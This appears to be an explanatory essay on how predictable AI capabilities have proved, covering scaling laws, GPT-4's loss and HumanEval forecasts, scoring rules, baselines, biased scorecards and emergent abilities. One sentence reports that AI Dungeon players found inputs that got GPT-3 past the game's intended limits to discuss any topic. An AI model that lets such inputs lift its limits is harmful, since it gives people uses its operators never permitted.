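# How well near-term AI capabilities have been predicted: the record of forecasts made from 2015 to 2024

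## The claim and the background needed to judge it

AI capability forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and often by when. A capability is what a system can do when tested, not how many people use it or how it affects them. Between 2015 and 2024, researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and members of the public published many such predictions. The target dates for most of the near-term ones, made up to about three years ahead, have now passed.

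Many plans for AI safety assume that people can foresee the capabilities of the next few months or years well enough to prepare for them. That claim is too vague to be right or wrong. An engineer may mean that a company can calculate one statistic about a model before training it. A civil servant may mean that a ministry can know in which year a chatbot will be able to help a criminal break into a power station. The engineer could be right even if the civil servant is badly wrong.

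### How developers build and test a language model

Many of the predictions concern language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

Developers build these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the correct token more likely next time. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text that it did not train on. To calculate it, testers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average over all the tokens. A model that gave the correct token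 a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it a probability of one every time would have a loss of zero. Some researchers call the same quantity log-perplexity.

The number is meaningful only for a particular text and a particular way of splitting text into tokens. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing the two companies' losses without adjusting for this makes Anthropic's models look further along than they are.

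In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. He also stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Reasoning models, public since September 2024, are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

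Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, cites a study of whether a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That would be 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and implies that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. More compute does not help by itself. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares model size, the amount of data and the length of training to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the gains from adding the others.

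A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. MMLU, a well-known example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and random guessing earns 25%. In another, HumanEval, systems write functions in the programming language Python, and the score is the share that work. A forecast of a benchmark score is easy to check afterwards, but it covers only the tasks that the benchmark's creators thought to include.

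### Four versions of the claim

The loss claim is the most modest. It holds that a developer who has trained a series of small models can work out the pretraining loss of a much larger one from its training compute. The tool is a scaling law, a formula that the developer fits to the small models. OpenAI (2023), in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, used this one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the lower limit on the loss.

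The benchmark claim is that people can predict test scores from training compute, just as they can predict loss. Predicting scores is more useful, since a lower loss has little value in itself, but it is also harder. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes smoothly. They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Reinforcement learning also makes loss a less reliable guide to scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

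The date claim is that people can foresee when a capability will arrive. Scaling laws don't include dates, so a forecaster also has to know how fast developers will add compute and how fast they will learn to use it better. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance in language modelling halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If these trends continue, compute will grow a thousandfold in five years, but with better algorithms included, the equivalent increase will take a little under three. Either rate can change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

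The effects claim is that people can foresee what a capability will do in the world. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but OpenAI described it as less capable than humans in many real-world situations. A model's effects also depend on who gets access to it, what else they need for their purpose, how other people have prepared, and which uses the developer never tested. For example, a perfect forecast of benchmark scores for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would not have included what happened with AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had adapted the model for fantasy role-playing. Ganguli and colleagues report that players found inputs that could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

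These versions run from less to more ambitious, but each needs its own evidence, because a forecaster can attempt one without first establishing the one before it. Someone can extrapolate from several years of benchmark scores to a date while knowing nothing about compute. A security expert may have sound judgment about what burglars would do with a new tool but no idea when it will go on sale.

### Who asserts the claim, and in which version

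OpenAI asserts the loss claim outright and the benchmark claim in part. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that the company could predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, namely its final loss and its pass rate on part of HumanEval, from models that used a thousandth of the compute or less. OpenAI also concedes that some capabilities "remain hard to predict." It gave safety as a reason for the work, arguing that a developer who has some idea of a model's capabilities before training can make better decisions about alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and release. It planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would adopt the same goal.

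A year earlier, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had accepted the loss claim but rejected much of the benchmark claim. In their introduction they write that "specific model capabilities, inputs, and outputs can't be predicted ahead of time." The body of the paper is milder, saying that performance on a specific task can "sometimes" emerge unpredictably and that, on average, lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks. Their argument needs the milder version. They hold that predictable loss makes large models a safer investment and so speeds up their development, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen when companies release the models. On this account, investors' confidence and safety researchers' worry are both reasonable.

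The debate is still divided in this way four years later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that competing companies could use loss to set shared safety standards. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted by Davidmanheim), and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. Kaplan, a co-author of Ganguli's, also considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, though he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His claim is too broad if it covers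 every capability, because OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-4's coding scores before training ended, but it agrees with what Pachocki wrote about the capabilities he expects.

Shah and colleagues' plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) relies on more than the loss claim. They take AGI to mean a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of the plan's five core assumptions is "approximate continuity", which holds that general capabilities grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps. This is close to the benchmark claim, but it covers capabilities in general and includes more inputs than compute. It is expressly not a date claim. If AI systems began to do AI research themselves, they could multiply the research effort so quickly that capabilities surged within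 months. Approximate continuity would still hold, because the inputs would have surged too.

Another part of the same plan, however, does depend on dates. To address the misuse of AI by criminals or hostile states, Shah and colleagues propose to define capability thresholds at which misuse could occur, and to prepare countermeasures in time "based on forecasts of when the threshold will be achieved". Continuity alone is not enough to produce such a forecast. They partly address this by favouring safety measures that developers can add quickly to their existing training methods if powerful systems arrive early. This makes the plan less dependent on the date claim, but dates are still needed for countermeasures that are slow to build.

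Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, instead assumes in *The Checklist* (2024) that "risk levels and capability levels track each other in a relatively predictable way". This is an effects claim, because it means that someone who knows what a model can do also knows roughly how much harm it could cause. Bowman acknowledges that nothing guarantees this. He uses the assumption to divide the company's future safety work into three phases according to the capabilities of its strongest models, each with a level of danger and a matching level of protection. In the first phase, AI cannot yet replace people in all jobs that they can do remotely. In the second it is starting to, and in the third it is broadly superhuman. He takes his list of goals more seriously than the division into phases. He assumes that AI able to replace remote workers will probably arrive by the end of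 the decade if it is possible at all, but he does not assume that anyone can say when particular dangers will appear. He lists good forecasts of dangerous capabilities among the things that still have to be developed.

### Why a forecast can be nearly right and still fail

Safety planners want to know when new capabilities will arrive because protections take time to build. Bowman expects the precautions for highly capable models to need long lead times and perhaps to cost more than any before them. Even the tests that show whether a model needs those precautions take many rounds to get right. Some mistakes also can't be undone. If a company trains a model under moderate security and only then discovers that it is dangerous, someone may already have stolen a copy.

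Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and the best forecast puts the dangerous capability eighteen months away. The company starts work in month six, expecting to finish just in time. If the capability arrives in month fifteen, most forecasters would consider the three-month error a good result, but the capability will exist for three months before the safeguard is ready. If it arrives in month twenty-one, the finished safeguard sits unused for three months, at some expense. Because errors of the same size can have very different consequences, a forecaster's average error is a poor guide to whether a plan would have worked.

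For severe harms, developers have to research and prepare countermeasures before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind the danger, a problem Shah and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." They accept that companies can handle some surprises through emergency efforts, provided that the jumps in capability are not too large or too frequent and stay within narrow skills. But they think such efforts take too many resources to sustain as a general strategy. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and at some point adequate protection requires more resources than anyone has.

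Buffers can also be too wide. Bowman warns that a developer whose rules forced a clearly unwarranted pause would suffer great harm and lose credibility. Anthropic's rules, as he described them in 2024, called for a buffer so that a test would give warning some way before the danger was real. He thought that well-supported forecasts could turn the design of those buffers from "guesswork" into something closer to science, and in some cases make the buffers narrower. The buffer needed depends on how far forecasts of AI capabilities usually miss, and in which direction.

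## How to turn a public statement into a scored prediction

Most public predictions about AI come from interviews, talks and essays, and few include a probability or a test. To score one, a reader has to find the original wording and date, decide whether it concerns a capability, and set a deadline, a test and a probability. The reader then has to establish what happened, calculate a score, and compare it with the score a very simple method would have received. The order matters because someone who already knows the outcome can choose a test that makes almost any vague statement look right or wrong.

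### From a sentence to a question

People often remember a prediction in different words from those the speaker used. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, labels this "Radiologists obsolete" and counts it as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

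A careful scorer would split Hinton's statement in two and test each half separately. The headcount is a fair test of his advice to stop training people, which depended on how many radiologists hospitals would need. It doesn't test his forecast of how well a program would do the work, because hospitals could keep hiring radiologists for years after software had overtaken them at reading scans. The dates don't fit well either, since the count begins two years before Hinton spoke and ends two years after the deadline.

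Five years from 2016 gives a deadline of 2021, but the scorer still needs a test for "do better". A narrow test might require a program to beat the average radiologist at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays, while a broad one might cover every kind of scan a radiologist reads. If the wording allows both, the scorer should write down both tests before looking at any results, and report both verdicts.

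Speakers have little reason to make their predictions easy to score. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a proposal for a public database of track records, points out that speakers benefit from being vague and take more risk when they are precise. It suggests either making vague statements precise or recording a general impression of whether the speaker was right. An impression is better than nothing, but it can't be averaged with numerical scores.

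Predictions that look precise can also be hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews its author's earlier prediction that AI would be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By mid-2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed the results, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write it up. The author called the prediction ambiguous, yet "beaten in spirit". A question about proofs alone would have had a clear answer.

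Hinton gave no number, and "completely obvious" could mean 95% or 99.9%. When a scorer can't recover an exact probability, they can at least set a bound. "Probably" means more than 50%, while a statement that something "could" happen is too weak to be worth scoring. Conditional predictions can also be hard to score. Bowman, for example, expected AI able to replace remote workers by the end of the decade, but only if such AI is possible at all. If none exists in 2030, either he was wrong about the date or the condition failed, and observers may not be able to tell which.

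To settle the outcome, the scorer needs a source named in advance and a rule for questions that lose their meaning. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviews a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April, so the organisers declared the question void. Results can also change after publication. Epoch AI corrected the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error.

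### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The most common way to score yes/no predictions comes from weather forecasting. For n questions, the Brier score is

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster earns 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time earns 1. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score, so older figures on that scale run from 0 to 2.

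If three of five forecast events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance has an error of 0.9 on each of the three and 0.1 on each of the other two. The score is the average squared error, (3 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.49, and lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% each time scores (3 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.09) / 5 = 0.33. Both do worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

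The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the average of −ln(qᵢ), where qᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This is the same calculation as pretraining loss, with events in place of tokens. The table also includes the constant forecast that would have scored best in hindsight, 60%.

| Probability given to all five | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 1.42 |
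| 30% | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If someone believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Without the squares, the expected penalty would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and someone who thought an event 60% likely would minimize it by claiming 100%. Counting hits and misses ignores how far a forecast is from 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a score that depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls cannot distinguish a forecast of 51% from one of 99%.

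The two rules differ most in how they treat overconfidence. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 for saying 10%. The logarithmic penalty doubles, from 2.3 at 10% to 4.6 at 1%, and is infinite at 0%. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) favours the logarithmic score partly because it can be interpreted directly in bits of information. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score while another, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic one. They warn that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Results from the two platforms are therefore not directly comparable.

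Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the events that a person called 80% likely should have happened. To check this, a scorer groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many in each group came true. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so those probabilities were too high. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The person who said 60% to all five questions in the example was perfectly calibrated, but those answers gave no indication of which three events would happen.

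Many AI predictions give a date or a quantity instead of a yes or no. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score by applying it to every possible threshold ("by 2027?", "by 2028?") and adding up the results. For a forecaster who names a single year, the score is the number of years by which the forecast was off. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* measures pace instead. It works out what would follow if progress continued at 65% of the speed depicted in the group's dated scenario of AI development. Either measure is more useful to a planner than "miss", because a miss could be three months late or thirty years late.

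### Why five results can amount to one surprise

Adding questions makes an average score more reliable only if their outcomes can differ from one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of five benchmark records being broken, and all five are. The Brier score is 0.49 whether or not the outcomes were independent. If they were independent, the forecast implied a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, that all five would be broken, so the forecaster was almost certainly too pessimistic. If one new training method would break either all five records or none, that probability was 30%, and we can conclude little from the result.

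As the 2025 survey was getting under way, OpenAI announced results for its reasoning model o3 that raised the best scores on two of the survey's five benchmarks. The best score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The best score on a third benchmark, which covers machine-learning research, barely changed.

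Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in exactly the same order. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single weighted sum of scores captures about half of the variation between models. The share is higher in studies with fewer benchmarks, at 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). But that last paper also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, the Python test, and a harder version of MMLU.

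Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent observations a correlated group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five questions with a correlation r of 0.73 are worth about 1.3 independent questions. This number is only an illustration, because r should be the correlation between the forecaster's errors, and Epoch AI's 0.73 is the correlation between models' rankings. That correlation is high partly because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. If r were 0.3, the five questions would be worth about 2.3 independent ones.

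Epoch AI distinguishes two possible reasons the scores move together. One underlying ability may drive them all, or developers may work on every skill separately because customers want them all. In the second case, a single discovery would not necessarily raise every score, though a surge in spending still could. Benchmark data look much the same in both cases.

### Two baselines

A score means little until the reader knows how hard the questions were. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecasters scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. It rained three times, and someone who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Forecasters are usually compared with such a baseline using a skill score, 1 − B/B₀, where B is their score and B₀ is the baseline's. Here it is 0.55, so the forecasters removed a little over half of the baseline's error. A skill score of zero or less means they did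 no better than the baseline.

The simplest baseline for AI capabilities is no change, which assumes that the best score at the deadline will be the same as today's. The 2025 survey gives enough data to test the median forecast against this baseline on four benchmarks. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and those in brackets use o3's score as the starting point.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error of forecast | Error of no change |
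|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0 (71.7) | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 25.9 (9.2) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0 (24) | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 38.7 (16.7) |

The median forecast beat a forecast of "no change" every time, which is easy to do in a field that moves this fast. On SWE-bench Verified, it won by only two points once o3's score was public.

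Trend continuation, which assumes that a quantity will keep growing at its recent rate, is a harder test. A fair baseline uses only what people could have known at the time. The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is an effect of AI rather than a capability but shows how the comparison works. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the true starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer to the result than the median was. But the survey had supplied an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, and tripling that gives $14.1 billion, which is further from the result than the median.

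Using a trend as the baseline also requires deciding how far back to start and whether to draw a straight line or a curve that flattens near the maximum score. If the scorer decides after seeing the result, the baseline is no more trustworthy than a test chosen in hindsight.

Anyone can produce either baseline in a few minutes without knowing anything about AI. If an expert's forecasts are less accurate than the baselines over many questions, a planner would have been better off ignoring the expert's numbers and extending the trend line. The expert may still have offered good reasons or useful warnings.

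### How scorecards mislead

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Its success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. AI Forecast Ledger, whose editors log what they call the "loudest" predictions, had settled five of twelve by August 2026 and counted one of those five (20%) as right.

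Much of the gap could come from how the two publishers choose which predictions to grade. The State of AI Report grades all of its own, while the ledger picks up claims that attracted attention, which favors extreme ones. The two lists also cover different things. Only one of the ledger's four misses, the claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, was graded on capability. The other three were graded on how many radiologists had jobs, how much code AI was writing and whether AI agents had joined the workforce. With only five cases, one hit would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 70%, even if the cases were a random and independent sample.

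Selecting predictions by whether they came true can produce any accuracy rate. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* presents eleven predictions, ten of them hits and one a partial hit. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 predictions by 30 people, all misses. Both pages are open about their selection, but a reader who saw only one of them would badly misjudge how predictable AI is.

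Scoring forecasters only on cases with extreme outcomes can even reverse their ranking. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who made the best use of the available information, with an "extremist", who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Across all cases, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Journalists tend to look for whoever predicted a dramatic year in AI after it has happened, and they will often find someone who makes that prediction every year.

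A complete record avoids that problem but not all the others. The State of AI Report attaches no probabilities to its predictions, so a risky one that comes true counts the same as a safe one. Its publishers argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions concern rare events, and that predicting "nothing unusual" would "score well and say nothing". That is fair for most of the list, but the hits also include safe predictions, such as that challengers would fail to weaken NVIDIA's position, that global AI governance would make limited progress, and that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019 (Waymo, the leader, drove 1.45 million).

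The publishers also grade their own predictions, as they acknowledge. They say they never edit the original wording. Yet State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the page with all the verdicts, notes that the 2024 edition broadened a forecast about a large AI company acquiring a chip company to "acquires or builds", and graded it a hit. Another hit, from 2021, was the forecast that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The model given as proof scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which is a near miss on the wording alone.

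Outside graders can be much harsher than the forecaster. The futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed to have been right on 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers rate 172 predictions for 2009 from one of Kurzweil's books. In one group, 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and in another, 30% were. Part of the disagreement was over how to count predictions. One rater marked as false a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and marked as true the remark that followed it, that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counting such a safe remark as a separate prediction raises the hit rate without showing any more foresight.

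Even an honest grader can't reliably score a forecast that doesn't define its terms. One of the State of AI Report's open forecasts reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Shah and colleagues' definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks. The 2025 survey asked about a related idea, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical tasks. A system could meet the first standard years before any system meets the second, so two people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

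Neither 57% nor 20% is an estimate of how predictable AI capabilities are. The predictions lack probabilities, so nobody can check either publisher's calibration or calculate a Brier score. They also lack a baseline for each question, so nobody can tell whether they beat a simple rule. On a generous count, only about a dozen of the State of AI Report's 69 forecasts concern what a system can do when tested. The rest are about investments, laws, chips, products and company behaviour.

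A better sample starts by choosing forecasters without regard to how accurate they were. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* quotes this rule, then disputes some of Luu's scoring. Luu could not give every futurist a percentage, because John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague and Buckminster Fuller's were too few. A scorer who drops such cases should report how many there were, because otherwise readers can't tell that the forecasters who were hardest to score are missing.

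## Predicting a model from the compute used to train it

Unlike futurists, developers can build a small version of the model they want to predict. They have good reason to, because training a large language model usually costs tens of millions of dollars and can take months, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI thought it infeasible to tune the full-sized GPT-4 by trial and error, so it built a training system that behaved predictably at every size and used small models to predict the large one's performance.

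### Fitting a curve to small models

OpenAI's formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, has three unknown constants. To find them, a developer trains a series of small models in the same way, each with more compute than the last, and measures their losses on the same held-out text. A program then finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the measurements. The developer puts the large model's compute into the formula to predict its loss.

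Take an invented example. Three models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses of 2.25, 2.00 and 1.80. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.25 and the second by 0.20, which is four fifths as much. If each further tenfold increase gives four fifths of the previous cut, all the cuts still to come add up to 0.80, and the loss can never fall below 1.00. That is c, the irreducible loss. It stays above zero because even a perfect model could not be sure which word a writer will choose next. The other constants come out at a = 1.25 and b = −0.097. For a model with a million units of compute, 10,000 times as much as the largest of the three, the formula gives

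L = 1.25 × 1,000,000^(−0.097) + 1.00 ≈ 1.33

Leaving out the irreducible term changes the prediction a lot. Without it, the prediction would be 1.18, because the loss fell by 10% from the second model to the third and would be expected to fall by 10% four more times. Small measurement errors also become larger errors in the prediction. If the third model's loss had been 1.81 instead of 1.80, the method that includes the irreducible term would have predicted 1.41. This is why developers train more than three small models and try to measure their losses precisely.

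The method goes back to 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, showed that loss falls smoothly as developers increase compute, the number of parameters and the amount of text. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should instead increase parameters and text in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same compute. A scaling law therefore describes one way of building models, and a developer who finds a better way will get a lower loss than it predicts.

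### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI measured loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 and at most a 10,000th of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* plots GPT-4's final loss against the fitted curve and describes the prediction as highly accurate, but doesn't quantify the error. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

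OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 in compute to predict GPT-4's loss. At the past rate of fourfold growth a year, the compute in the largest training runs takes between six and seven years to grow that much. OpenAI still could not have made the prediction six years in advance, because it trained the small models with GPT-4's own methods, which nobody had then.

Predicting what GPT-4 would be able to do was harder. OpenAI chose HumanEval, the set of Python problems, and looked at how often a model's attempts at each problem worked. Averaged over a group of problems, the logarithm of this pass rate roughly followed

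−mean(ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. Suppose that a small model has a pass rate of 10% on every problem and that k is 0.2. The left-hand side is then 2.30. Multiplying the compute by a thousand divides this by about 4, which leaves 0.58, or a typical pass rate of 56%.

OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, for which OpenAI calls the prediction very accurate. OpenAI says the other five predictions were almost as good, though the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4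 did worse than predicted.

That is good evidence about problems that small models can sometimes solve. The method can't handle problems that they never solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and a very low one is hard to estimate. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit would solve at least once given enough attempts. A safety planner may care most about the excluded problems, since a new dangerous ability is one that earlier models did not show. OpenAI also published no advance prediction for HumanEval as a whole, on which GPT-4 scored 67.0% and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, 48.1%.

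The report describes one kind of task on which OpenAI could not predict performance. A public competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and regardless of whether they won. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but it rose with GPT-4, so extending the trend from smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

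People outside OpenAI had to guess at the inputs. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* reviews its author's earlier forecast, which estimated GPT-4's loss from published scaling laws and converted it to a score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. The forecast assumed that scores rise linearly as loss falls and that GPT-4 would include no major improvement in algorithms. It predicted a score of 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The previous record was 75.2%, so the forecast predicted 4.2 points of an 11.2-point improvement. The retrospective describes the loss forecast as fairly accurate, which suggests that most of the error came from converting loss into a score.

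### Why a smooth loss can produce a sudden ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones have. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that models below a certain size score near chance or show no trend on such tasks. A developer with only small models would have no sign that larger ones would have the ability, even if the loss were falling exactly as predicted.

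Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and is equally accurate on each. Its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
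| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If each tenfold increase in compute added ten points to the accuracy per step, a developer who tested the first three models would see scores of 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8%, and might decide that models were still far from being able to do the task. Two models later the score would be 35%, even though accuracy per step had kept rising by the same ten points each time.

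Taking logarithms, as OpenAI did with HumanEval, makes the trend easier to see, because the logarithm of the success rate on a ten-step task is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per step. But measuring low success rates still takes many attempts. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Still, people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program that crashes on its last line may be useless. Similarly, thresholds for dangerous capabilities usually concern whether a model can complete an attack. Knowing the accuracy per step helps to predict this, but any error compounds over the steps. If a forecaster expects 90% accuracy per step and is off by three percentage points in either direction, the success rate on a ten-step task could be anywhere from 25% to 48%.

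*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that well-chosen scoring rules reduce the irregularity in model performance without eliminating it. Lourie and colleagues cite work on breakthroughs that remain "stubbornly emergent" under other measures. Schaeffer's argument therefore explains many surprises, but a particular ability may still arrive suddenly.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from a model's overall loss, for a reason Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, and the overall loss does not contain that information. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 30% and the most probable wrong one 25%, while a larger model gives them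 40% and 45%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, 0.92 instead of 1.20, but gets the question wrong.

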